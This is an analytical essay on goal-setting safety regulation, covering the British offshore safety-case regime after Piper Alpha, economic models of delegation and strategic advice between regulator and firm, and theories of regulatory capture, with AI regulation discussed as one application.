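# Developer Expertise, Information Asymmetry and Capture in Goal-Setting Regulation of Novel Technology

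## How goal-setting regulation divides the work between firm and regulator

Goal-setting regulation states the result a firm must achieve and leaves the firm to work out how. Prescriptive regulation also specifies the design, test or working practice the firm must use. British regulators set goals for workplace safety, food and the work of solicitors, among other fields, and several countries do so for oil platforms or railways. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018) describes the difference as one of responsibility. Under detailed rules, officials are responsible for writing and enforcing the right ones, whereas under goals the firm is responsible for judging what will meet the objective.

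Evacuating a burning oil platform is one example. A prescriptive rule might require enclosed lifeboats with places for 150 per cent of the people on board, and an inspector could check it by counting seats. The *Offshore Installations (Prevention of Fire and Explosion, and Emergency Response) Regulations* (1995), in their Northern Ireland version, instead require arrangements that will ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the safe evacuation of everyone. Because counting seats is not enough to check this, the firm has to show that its people could leave this particular platform, in the waters where it stands, when the usual way off has failed.

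Britain uses both. The regulations set the goal, and the 150 per cent figure is in a code of practice approved by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. A firm that follows the code meets the regulation, and a firm that prefers another method must justify it, according to the US Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Decker found that regulators rarely use either approach in a pure form.

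### How Britain came to set goals

By 1970 British safety law had grown piecemeal for more than a century. It consisted of nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments, according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, and a new factory regulation took an average of five years to go from first draft to law. Even so, the historian Mike Esbester notes, around five million people had no protection under these laws.

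The government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the system. Its 1972 report concluded that there was too much law and that much of it missed the real causes of harm. *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (Allison, 1995) repeats one of its examples: of 270 accidents on 140 construction sites in 1966, only 19 per cent could be attributed to breaches of legislation. Robens wanted industry to take charge of its own safety problems within a simpler legal framework. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed, and with it the HSE. Allison, who ran the HSE's offshore division, named two principles behind its work: those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and the controls should be proportionate to the risk. History of OSH adds that some critics have called the Robens philosophy naive.

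The new approach did not reach the North Sea, where the Department of Energy was still enforcing detailed rules modelled largely on shipping law when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and published his report on 12 November 1990. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised it for the House of Commons that afternoon, as recorded in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. He said that gas had exploded in a compression module and that poor communication and weak management at the operator, Occidental, lay behind the explosion. Officials had inspected the platform regularly, found faults and even won a prosecution, but they had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, instead stressed that the department had employed eight full-time field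 inspectors for 217 installations, and he quoted Cullen's description of them as "inadequately trained, guided and led".

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Every operator would have to submit a "safety case" for each installation, and responsibility for regulation would pass to the HSE. Goals would replace most of the detailed rules, though Cullen expected some prescription to remain. The Safety Case Regulations came in 1992. According to Allison, the goal-setting regulations that followed them removed over 80 per cent of the older prescriptive law.

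New Zealand later made the same change for its railways. An inquiry in 2000 found an approved safety system of 1,000 to 2,000 documents and some 100,000 drawings, too large for anyone to manage (Ballantyne, 2017, *A Rail Tale*). A 2005 Act replaced it with a general duty on operators to avoid causing death or serious injury so far as reasonably practicable, and a safety case that the regulator must approve.

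### The life of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes the safety case. "Developer" here means the firm that designs or operates the technology and is legally responsible for its safety, which older British texts call the "duty holder".

The firm first lists everything that could cause a major accident on the installation, including fire, explosion, ship collision, helicopter crash, loss of stability and diving accidents. It must consult its workers' safety representatives, though it need not adopt their proposals. At this stage the firm and its workforce hold nearly all the knowledge, and the firm alone decides what goes on the list. If it overlooks a hazard, no one will notice the omission unless an outsider happens to think of that hazard.

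Next the firm chooses its controls and how to maintain them. Here too the firm knows the most and makes the decision, within any minimum standards the law retains. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) gives the example of the temporary refuge, where workers shelter during a fire. Barrell, Allison's predecessor at the HSE, expected each firm to determine what refuge its installation needed and then demonstrate that it was adequate.

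The firm must then argue that it has cut risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, a firm may refuse any precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent, but under ALARP the cost must be grossly out of proportion to the risk. Suppose a fire wall costs £1.2 million and would prevent harm valued at £1 million. The firm could leave it out under the ordinary test but must build it under ALARP, because the excess is small. If the wall cost £50 million, the firm would have a good argument for refusing. Barrell stressed that the burden of proof stays with the firm.

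Nobody has fixed the ratio at which disproportion becomes gross. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, calls the test vague and says that courts may look to good industry practice for guidance, although following it does not guarantee that a firm has done enough. The HSE at first favoured numerical cost-benefit analysis and later came to rely more on good practice. This affects the balance of knowledge between firm and regulator because industry bodies write many of the standards that define good practice. For example, the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil and gas industry's trade association, publishes a standard on equipment to prevent well blowouts that helps firms win acceptance in Britain.

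Once the firm submits the case, the regulator can begin its challenge, in which someone with the skill, access and power to reject the argument tests it critically. Most of what the regulator knows at this point is what the firm has chosen to write down, typically several hundred pages. HSE specialists in fields such as well engineering and emergency planning read the document and question particular decisions, usually by asking for more detail or a better justification. The Transportation Research Board's committee found that a division of about 125 people reviewed about 100 cases a year and charged the operators for the time.

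Hopkins and Ballantyne differ on how deeply a regulator should question a firm's technical choices. Hopkins expects a regulator to challenge a firm that relies on an inadequate technical standard and to press for the best international one. Ballantyne, an adviser at New Zealand's rail regulator, wants assessors to resist using their own technical expertise to double-check the operator's choice of safety measures. They should instead judge how well the operator has argued for that choice, since a regulator that selects the measures begins to own the risk. The two views therefore require different staff. Hopkins wants people who can talk as equals to a company's risk managers, while Ballantyne values broad expertise, in governance and assurance as well as in railways, over deep expertise.

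The regulator alone decides whether to accept or reject a safety case, and an offshore installation may not lawfully operate in British waters without an accepted one. Onshore chemical plants at the time only had to submit a report. Barrell defended the stricter offshore rule by arguing that it would make no sense to require a firm to demonstrate safety and then not judge the demonstration. The power is hard to use. By November 1993 the HSE had received 216 cases, with two years to assess them, and rejecting the case for an existing platform could have meant shutting it down. Progress was slow until the HSE simplified its assessment and agreed that each operator would submit one model case, which the two sides could use to settle the general issues.

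Once the regulator accepts the case, the firm is legally required to do what it promised. Inspectors go offshore to check that the controls described in the case exist and work. These visits give the regulator knowledge of its own, although the operator usually has notice and the team stays two or three days. In 2015 the HSE carried out 135 planned inspections and 92 investigations and found more than 750 failures to comply. It served enforcement notices in 35 instances and resolved the rest by other means. Those figures are consistent with either cooperative problem-solving or leniency. The firm must also review the case thoroughly every five years, or sooner after a significant change.

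### Where goal-setting sits among kinds of rule

Labels such as "performance-based" and "goal-based" cause much confusion. The National Academies committee proposed two plainer questions, which together sort rules into four types. The first is whether a rule commands a means (something the firm must do) or an end (something the firm must achieve or avoid). The second is whether it addresses one contributor to the risk (micro) or the whole problem (macro).

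| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Fit a particular type of valve (usual label: "prescriptive") | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time ("performance-based") |
| **Macro** | Analyse the risks, then write and follow a safety management plan ("management-based") | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards ("general duty") |

The British offshore regime contains all four types of rule. The lifeboat figure is a micro-means rule, the evacuation goal is a micro-end, and the general duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable is a macro-end. The safety case is a macro-means rule. It is a form of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to analyse its own risks and to write and follow a plan for managing them. A firm therefore breaches the safety case regulations if its risk analysis is poor or it neglects its plan, but an accident alone is not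 a breach. The committee emphasised this because many people, including some of its own members at the outset, had wrongly assumed that such regimes hold firms to a measured safety result.

Major accidents are so rare that a regulator could wait decades for the accident record to show whether a platform was safe. The regulator therefore judges the firm's reasoning about safety instead, and the firm usually knows more about that subject than the regulator does.

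### The terms of the dispute

This situation, in which one party knows things about the risk that the other does not, is called information asymmetry. American pipelines, for example, differ so much in design, operation and surroundings that the federal pipeline regulator cannot identify every source of danger. It therefore requires operators to find and manage risks that it would not otherwise know about.

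Capture occurs when an industry's influence lastingly shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Charles Woolfson alleged something similar in the North Sea, arguing in *Times Higher Education* that the offshore industry effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations in its negotiations with the regulator after Piper Alpha. Allison, by contrast, said that managers and workers had both contributed greatly to drafting the new rules. Close consultation can look much the same whether or not it has shifted the result, so evidence of contact between firms and officials does not establish capture.

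In self-certification, the firm declares that it meets the requirement, and nobody independent decides whether it does. Hopkins gives the example of the Royal Air Force, which approved the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft internally, at a "customer acceptance conference". No outside regulator examined the case, which had missed the hazards that destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

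Under delegated certification, the regulator authorises the firm's employees, or a private body, to make findings of compliance on its behalf. The US offshore regulator, for instance, requires operators to use accredited private auditors to check their safety management programmes. The regulator lacked the capability to accredit the auditors itself, so it gave that task to the Center for Offshore Safety, which belongs to the American Petroleum Institute.

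There are three competing views of this division of work. The first is that the developer should do the safety reasoning, because it understands a new technology better than any official writing rules for it. The second is that a regulator that knows less than the firm and depends on the industry for expertise cannot properly test the firm's argument and ends up accepting it on trust. The third is that goal-setting can work, provided the regulator is competent, independent and well funded, as Hopkins insists, and has the power to say no.

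## The case for leaving safety reasoning to the developer

The first argument for leaving safety reasoning to the developer is its knowledge of the technology. The firm that builds a machine has the test results and fault records, and its engineers know things nobody has written down, such as which gauge reads high in cold weather. The firm can also change the design. An official who finds a weakness can refuse permission or demand a correction, but the firm still has to work out how to fix it.

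*Safety and Health at Work* (Robens et al., 1972) applied this reasoning to ordinary factories and building sites. The committee asked who could influence daily work on the shop floor. Britain had hundreds of thousands of workplaces, too many for inspectors to visit often enough to have that influence. Directors had the money and power to set priorities, and supervisors were on the spot to see whether the precautions worked. The committee therefore placed the main responsibility on those who create the risks and those who work with them. It saw "severe practical limits" to what outside agencies could achieve. It still wanted inspectors and some regulations, but it thought the state should mostly influence attitudes.

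Practitioners in hazardous industries make a similar case today. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* (2026) summarises a June meeting of about 30 senior people from major-hazard industries and their regulators. They held that good safety decisions rest on judgement, that the most valuable judgement comes from experience, and that an inspector who has never worked in an industry is poorly placed to make proportionate decisions about it. The obvious remedy is to recruit inspectors from the firms they will oversee, which critics of goal-setting consider dangerous in itself.

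### What outsiders' rules miss

Rules go out of date, and officials are slow to replace them. When the Robens committee reported, the law still contained 1902 regulations on making felt hats and 1903 regulations on cutting files by hand. The regulations on lead compounds dealt with a process nobody used any more. Those for chemical works dated from 1922, long before modern petrochemical plants. Firms were rapidly adopting new chemicals and storing explosive and flammable materials in quantities few people had imagined ten years earlier. Parliament tended to act only after a disaster. It introduced controls on new drugs after thalidomide, and on mine tips after one collapsed onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966.

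The committee also thought the rules addressed the wrong causes. Most of them concerned physical conditions such as machine guards, lighting and ventilation. But about four-fifths of reported factory accidents came from simple events like falls and handling materials, and perhaps only one in six of these involved a breach of a specific regulation. In the survey of construction sites described earlier, the inspectors judged that extra regulations would not have helped, because most accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

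These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Accidents that machine guards prevent never enter the statistics, so most of the remaining accidents will be ones that no rule covers, even if the rules work very well. The committee itself quoted the Chief Inspector of Factories as writing that physical safeguards now prevented a very large number of the accidents they could prevent. Factory deaths had fallen from 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. The one-in-six figure therefore supports the narrower claim that by 1970 more rules of the same kind would have added little.

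Another objection to detailed rules is that they lead firms to comply instead of think. Robens had argued in his 1970 book *Human Engineering*, quoted in History of OSH, that safety law made managers resentful and kept their attention on its minimum requirements. His committee found that people had come to see safety as a matter of detailed rules from outside, and it blamed this for the apathy that it considered the main cause of accidents. It saw the same risk in a proposal to make every firm above a certain size appoint a safety officer, warning that other managers might then act as though they had less responsibility for safety.

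The evidence for this effect came largely from visits and submissions. One firm whose board took safety seriously had an accident rate about a fifth of its industry's average. But it achieved that record under the old law, so detailed rules had not stopped its managers from thinking about safety.

The Trades Union Congress told the committee that it opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care. It also wanted more inspectors and higher fines. According to the historian Chris Sirrs, whose work History of OSH draws on, the committee seems to have quickly dismissed the request for more resources. But the unions later supported the report as an advance on the existing system.

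Robens's own record complicated his case, because the organisation he had led gave the public a false account of a risk that it had created and was best placed to understand. As chairman of the National Coal Board, which owned the Aberfan tip, he at first wrongly blamed the disaster on unknown springs beneath it. Evidence emerged that the springs were common knowledge, and the official tribunal criticised the Board for taking so long to admit liability.

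### Artificial intelligence as a case for flexible rules

If rules for hat-making could fall behind, rules for artificial intelligence should fall behind much faster. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, base their argument on this in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They think fixed rules about design or performance, which they call "guardrails", cannot be the main way of regulating AI because the technology varies too much and changes too quickly.

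A regulation has to generalise, which works when the things it covers are fairly similar and the causes of their failures are understood. AI systems do jobs as different as recommending films, detecting tumours and steering cars. They also differ in internal structure, training data and training methods, any of which can alter how a system behaves. Users also keep finding new tasks for general-purpose models. A regulator would have to anticipate the hazards of all these combinations and revise the rules whenever developers changed their systems.

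To illustrate the problem, Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A system could still discriminate by relying on postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban might even make matters worse by preventing developers from finding and correcting the bias.

Rules about results have a different problem. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese points out that a regulator who sets a performance standard must be able to define the result clearly and then monitor it. Standards bodies have so far asked for algorithms that are "fair" or "safe", which is too general to test, and no one has settled how safe an algorithm must be. Existing tests still work for some narrow uses, such as a car brake that uses AI, but there is no equivalent test for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes.

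The two researchers therefore favour management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash. The firm's plan would have to cover its system's purpose, and the firm would have to revise the plan as the system changes. The law could also require particular practices, such as "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Regulators would inspect the firm's records and could require outside audits, but they would not need to know as much about each system as its developer does.

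Under goal-setting in the strict sense, the law sets the result a firm must achieve. Coglianese and Crum doubt that a regulator can specify even that result for general-purpose AI, so the firm would have to identify the harms as well as the precautions. They see this as an advantage because it forces firms to define dangers that are still vague.

They also cite evidence from other industries. Toxic pollution fell in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after food producers had to write safety plans. Scientists already knew how to measure the hazards in both cases, which is less true of AI. Coglianese adds in his essay that the long-term evidence is less clear and that firms' diligence may fade.

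Coglianese and Crum's most concrete AI example depends on an outsider. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was or whether their paths would meet. The two researchers suggest that a regulator or auditor who reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. If so, the developer's knowledge was not enough in this case, and someone else had to spot what the plan was missing. Coglianese and Crum accept the general point, and warn that without continuing oversight firms may produce plans merely for show. They would also allow some specific rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

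### Making the argument and owning the risk

Supporters of goal-setting also argue that it makes developers take responsibility for safety. Engineers who have to argue that a design is safe must think about how it could fail, but they can follow a rule without doing so. Ballantyne therefore warns that if regulators select the precautions and one fails, the firm can reply that it did what they asked.

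Economists have a version of this argument. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to make a decision from effective control over it, which they call real authority. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give one reason for the effect on initiative: people with little influence over a decision have little to gain from finding out which decision is right.

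Participants in the Hazards Forum meeting thought British practice had moved away from this ideal. They said many firms now read ALARP as "as low as the regulator will permit". Different inspectors can reach different conclusions about the same installation, and officials sometimes tell an operator who asks for clarity that only a court can decide. Because the operator alone bears the consequences of a wrong guess, it may be rational for it to do more than the law requires rather than argue.

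The documents have grown accordingly. Those for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and hardly any offshore workers read them. Firms are reluctant to revise them because a revision reopens questions the regulator had settled. Hazards Forum wants to return the safety case to the people who operate the plant. It points to the Sellafield nuclear site, which presents its evidence at three levels of depth for three audiences, and to Britain's Low Level Waste Repository, where a change to one part of a digital safety case carries through to the others. Nobody at the meeting argued for less regulation. The summary suggests that a day on site with an experienced inspector may reveal more than the document.

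The summary reports opinions and gives no accident figures to support them. Firms also have an interest in describing their regulator's demands as excessive, although the presence of regulators at the meeting makes the account somewhat more credible. If the account is right, it is awkward for supporters of goal-setting, because these firms already work under goals and still wrote for the regulator, even though they were free to choose their own precautions. Their complaint also describes the reverse of capture, since the firms say they defer to officials.

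### A model of the trade-off

None of these arguments settles how much freedom a firm should have when its interests differ from the public's. Economists study this as the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. A principal (here, the regulator) must make a decision, and an agent (the firm) knows more but wants a somewhat different outcome. The principal cannot tie payments to what the agent knows and can only widen or narrow the agent's choices.

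Let θ be the right level of precaution, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The firm knows θ and the regulator does not. Zero is the least precaution that could be right, so a firm could still go below it. For the temporary refuge on an oil platform, suppose 0 means walls that withstand fire for 60 minutes and 1 means walls that withstand it for 120. Because precautions cost money, the firm wants a level lower than θ by b. If b is 0.1, it wants walls that last six minutes less than they should. The regulator's loss is the squared error, (y − θ)², where y is the level the firm builds, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

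Suppose first that the regulator writes a fixed rule. Its best choice is the midpoint, ½, which is 90 minutes in the example. The average squared distance between ½ and a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Under full delegation the firm builds θ − b, so the error is always b and the loss is b², however little the regulator knows. Delegation beats the fixed rule when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. This threshold is the standard deviation of θ, which measures the regulator's uncertainty. If experience halved the range of possible answers, the threshold would also halve, to about 0.14. This formalises the claim that novelty favours the developer, because the less a regulator knows, the more bias it should tolerate in exchange for the firm's knowledge.

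A regulator could instead ask the firm for advice and then decide for itself, but the advice cannot be exact. If the regulator believed every figure, the firm would report figures below the true ones, and the regulator would learn to discount them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in such a situation the informed party in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth.

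With two intervals that meet at x, the regulator responds to a "low" report with the middle of the lower interval, x/2, and to a "high" report with the middle of the upper one, (1 + x)/2. The firm must be indifferent between the two reports when θ is exactly x, since otherwise it would misreport values close to x. Its preferred level, x − b, must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

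x − b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = ½ + 2b.

If b is 0.1, x is 0.7. The firm in effect tells the regulator only whether the refuge needs more or less than 102 minutes, and the regulator orders 111 minutes if it needs more and 81 if it needs less. An interval of width w adds w³/12 to the loss, so the total is [x³ + (1 − x)³]/12. This simplifies to 1/48 + b², which is 1/48 more than the loss from full delegation. More than two intervals are possible only if b is below 1/12. Once b reaches ¼, the lower interval covers the whole range, the regulator learns nothing from the advice, and the loss returns to 1/12. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar but more general result, that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice, provided the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

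The regulator can also delegate above a minimum, m. The firm then builds θ − b if that is at least m, and otherwise builds m. The minimum takes effect whenever θ is below m + b, and the average loss is

(m³ + b³)/3 + b²(1 − m − b).

The derivative with respect to m is m² − b², so the loss is smallest when m equals b. Setting m = b gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³ for b up to ½. *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) derives the same expression for the mirror-image case, in which the agent wants too much and the principal sets a maximum. If b is 0.2, the best minimum is also 0.2, or 72 minutes, and it takes effect whenever θ is below 0.4. The average right level in that range is 0.2, so the minimum is correct on average for the cases it affects, although it makes some firms build more than they need.

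The table gives the regulator's average loss under each arrangement.

| Firm's bias (b) | Fixed rule | Full delegation | Firm advises, regulator decides | Delegation above a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

When b, the gap between the firm's interests and the public's, is 0.1, full delegation removes 88 per cent of the loss from a fixed rule written with no knowledge of the right answer. When b is 0.3, full delegation does worse than the fixed rule, even though the firm knows just as much. Expertise therefore justifies full delegation only while the firm's interests are close to the public's. Adding a minimum standard makes almost no difference when they are very close, but at 0.3 it removes 40 per cent of the loss from full delegation, which makes delegation better than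 the fixed rule again. Delegation with a minimum remains better until b reaches ½, where the minimum becomes the fixed rule. British offshore law has roughly this form, because it kept some minimum standards beneath its goals.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the firm knows the right answer, but the developer of a new technology may not. It also assumes that the regulator knows b, but a firm has good reason to appear more cautious than it is. Suppose the regulator believes that b is 0.1 and sets the minimum at that value. The loss is 0.063 if b is really 0.3, which is still lower than under a fixed rule, but 0.102 if b is really 0.4, which is higher. The squared error also gives the same loss to a refuge that is ten minutes too strong as to one that is ten minutes too weak. A regulator who worried more about weak refuges would set a higher minimum.

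Advice does badly in the table because the regulator has no way to check it. Arve and Honryo examine the case where the agent, here the firm, can disclose the truth or stay silent but cannot lie. A firm that needs very little precaution would disclose its evidence to avoid a stricter requirement. The regulator would then infer that silent firms need more, which gives the next firm a reason to disclose, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

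The two sides then settle on a level together. If the firm's wishes have weight a, between 0 and 1, the result misses the right level by ab and the loss is (ab)². This is better than delegation above a minimum whenever a² is less than 1 − (4/3)b. For b = 0.2, that holds when a is below about 0.86. A regulator that can obtain and understand the firm's evidence should therefore take part in the decision, even if the firm dominates the negotiation. The economic case for leaving the decision to the developer is strongest where the regulator cannot check what the firm tells it.

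Dessein also found that a principal who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This appears to count against the HSE's power to reject an offshore safety case. But the principal in Dessein's model has to judge the proposal while knowing less than the agent, so the result applies less clearly to a regulator whose specialists have spent months questioning the case.

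The economists Ball and Gao study how delegation affects what an agent tries to learn when discovering the right answer takes effort. When the agent's bias is small, the principal does best to forbid choices close to the one the agent would make without investigating. A safety regulator could copy this by refusing the industry's standard solution, so that each firm had to study its own plant. But the regulator would then refuse the standard solution even at plants where it was correct.

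In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn about, which can reverse the ranking in the table. An expert who will make the decision learns only which action is best for the expert. An expert who has to convince a separate decision-maker may, under certain conditions, gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and advice then works better than delegation. A firm that must persuade a regulator therefore has more reason to study how much precaution the public needs than a firm that controls the decision, which may instead study how much precaution suits the firm.

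## The case that the regulator ends up trusting the firm

Critics of goal-setting think that, over time, a firm trying to persuade a regulator learns more about what the regulator will accept than about how much precaution the public needs. A document written to show that a system is safe will tend to leave out evidence that it is not, and a less expert reader will not notice the omission. A regulator that depends on the industry for its knowledge then gradually adopts the industry's view of the risk, and approval becomes so routine that the firm in effect certifies itself.

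No single author defends this whole chain of argument. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the argument about one-sided documents, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Economists and legal scholars explained how regulators come to side with an industry. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, came closest to making the claim about self-certification in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), which opposes bringing British safety cases to the United States.

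### Arguments written to show that a system is safe

Leveson objects in her lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, that it is always possible to argue that something is safe, and to produce evidence for it, whether it is safe or not. She blames confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that support a conclusion one already holds or has set out to prove. Even if two engineers are honest and equally skilled, the one whose job is to show that a refuge will keep out smoke for 90 minutes will collect the tests in which it did, while the one whose job is to find out how smoke could get in will look at worn door seals and at workers who prop the doors open.

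An example shows how much selective reporting can mislead a regulator. Suppose a sound door passes a fire test nine times in ten and a defective design passes six times in ten. A regulator who thinks the two equally likely receives a report of five tests, all passed. If the firm ran only those five, a sound door had a 59 per cent chance of this result and a defective one had 8 per cent, so the regulator can be 88 per cent confident that the door is sound. But suppose the firm ran ten tests, blamed any failures on a faulty test rig, and reported five passes. A sound door will almost always pass at least five tests in ten, and a defective one will do so 83 per cent of the time. A regulator who knew how the firm had chosen its results should be only 55 per cent confident.

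Nothing in that report is false. A reader who knew that firms usually run ten tests would ask about the other five. A new kind of door may have no usual number of tests, so the regulator has less reason to ask.

Leveson rejects an argument for safety as the basis for approval, but she does not object to letting developers choose their methods. Her slides describe an American military standard that requires developers to identify, track and control hazards throughout a system's life but does not tell them how. In a 2014 mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she wrote that a required process avoids confirmation bias because the firm does not select what the regulator sees. Her slides also describe how analysts who were not advocates for a new American missile defence system looked for ways it could launch by accident. They found so many that testing and deployment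 stopped for six months, and in many of these cases every component was working as intended.

That example supports looking for hazards, but it does not show that a required process is free of bias. Someone still has to decide when the search has gone far enough, and an engineer who expects to find nothing may stop early.

Leveson thinks the bias also affects the reader. According to Andrew Rae, another contributor to the thread, she had suggested that a regulator who works from the firm's argument starts to think like the firm instead of acting as its adversary. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if the problem was so serious, it did not badly affect the engineers whom the American aviation regulator authorises to approve designs. He wrote this four years before the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes drew attention to that system of delegated certification.

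Other specialists mostly accept that the bias exists. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that firms write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

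Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the offshore regime at the HSE in the 1990s, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed with her about confirmation bias and said it was why British and Australian regulators put so much weight on rigorous challenge. He also pointed out that she gave no source for her statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, and he said the published North Sea data did not support it. They agreed that there were few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work.

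With so little evidence, people tend to rely on their assumptions. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, describe supporters of goal-setting and supporters of detailed rules as holding different "worldviews". Whether goal-setting brings benefits or pitfalls depends on whether its supporters' assumptions are true. Rae and McDermid reached no definitive conclusion about whether evidence could favour one worldview over the other.

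### How a regulator comes to share the industry's view

Wilkinson's answer depends on a regulator willing and able to challenge the firm, but Britain's first offshore officials were not able to. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how the government opened the North Sea to exploration in 1964 with licences copied almost word for word from those used on land. The government had no safety rules for drilling at sea, so the minister told firms to follow a code issued by the Institute of Petroleum, an oil industry body. In December 1965 the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank and 13 men died.

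Officials who borrow a code because they have nothing else are dependent on the industry but not necessarily captured, since they could replace the code once they knew more. Capture requires something that keeps regulation tilted towards the industry, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms.

**Material interest.** George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A favourable rule may be worth millions to a few firms while costing each member of the public very little, so the firms organise and the public does not. His examples include the weight limits American states placed on trucks in the 1930s, when the railways wanted protection from a new competitor. As an example of cruder inducements, Steinzor cites press reports that staff of the Minerals Management Service,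 then the US offshore regulator, accepted meals, gifts and sporting trips from the companies they oversaw.

Novelty makes the imbalance worse because the people a new technology will harm usually do not know it yet, so the developers may be the only organised group with a stake in the rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's argument to technology companies and expects the largest to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He uses this to argue against writing any special laws for new technology, and would rely instead on general law such as liability for harm.

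In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled what a firm gains by buying a regulator's favour. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a firm. The agency sometimes discovers a fact about the firm that the legislature cannot see, for instance that the firm's costs are low enough for it to charge less. The agency can hide this fact but cannot invent one. The firm earns more if the fact stays hidden, so it is willing to pay for the agency's silence, but it would have no reason to pay an agency that knew only what everyone else knew.

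The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose an inspector learns that a refuge needs stronger walls, which would cost the firm £10 million to build. If there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else will discover the problem anyway, the inspector's silence is worth £1 million to the firm. If that chance is 10 per cent, because hardly anyone else understands the design, silence is worth £9 million. Favours are an inefficient way to pay, so suppose each pound the firm spends on them is worth 20 pence to the inspector. The largest benefit the firm would be willing to offer the inspector then rises from £200,000 to £1.8 million, and the government would need rewards or penalties nine times as large to keep the inspector honest.

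In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature can also reduce what the firm has at stake by choosing price rules that make its profits depend less on the hidden fact. A legal minimum for refuge walls would have a similar effect. The firm would have to meet the minimum whatever the inspector found, so hiding the finding could save it only the cost of exceeding the minimum.

A firm can also gain influence by telling the regulator more than it can absorb. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, called this "information capture" in 2010. American agencies must respond to every significant comment on a proposed rule, and a company that leaves out a point may be unable to raise it later in court, so its lawyers have good reason to submit everything. Officials spend their time answering the companies, and public-interest groups that cannot afford the experts they would need drop out.

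Wagner was writing about how agencies make rules, but a safety case of several hundred pages can overwhelm an assessor in a similar way. The firm need not intend this, since a cautious engineer will also include everything. An experienced assessor knows which 20 pages matter for a familiar platform, but for a new design may have to ask the firm, which then guides the reading of its own case.

**Shared identity and status.** Regulators may come to agree with an industry without receiving anything from it. James Kwak, an American legal scholar, called this "cultural capture" in 2014. He argued that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. His main example was finance before the 2008 crisis. Regulators saw the bankers who designed complicated new securities as the experts on modern finance,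 and an official who questioned these products risked appearing not to understand them.

Observers of the North Sea had a similar worry much earlier. After a blowout in Norwegian waters in 1977, a British government committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed offshore safety and decided to leave it with the Department of Energy, which also licensed exploration. Paterson quotes two dissenting members, who warned of the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between officials and industry. A ban on gifts would not have prevented either. Officials depend more on such cues when a technology is new, because when there is little evidence about a claim, they have to rely more on who is making it.

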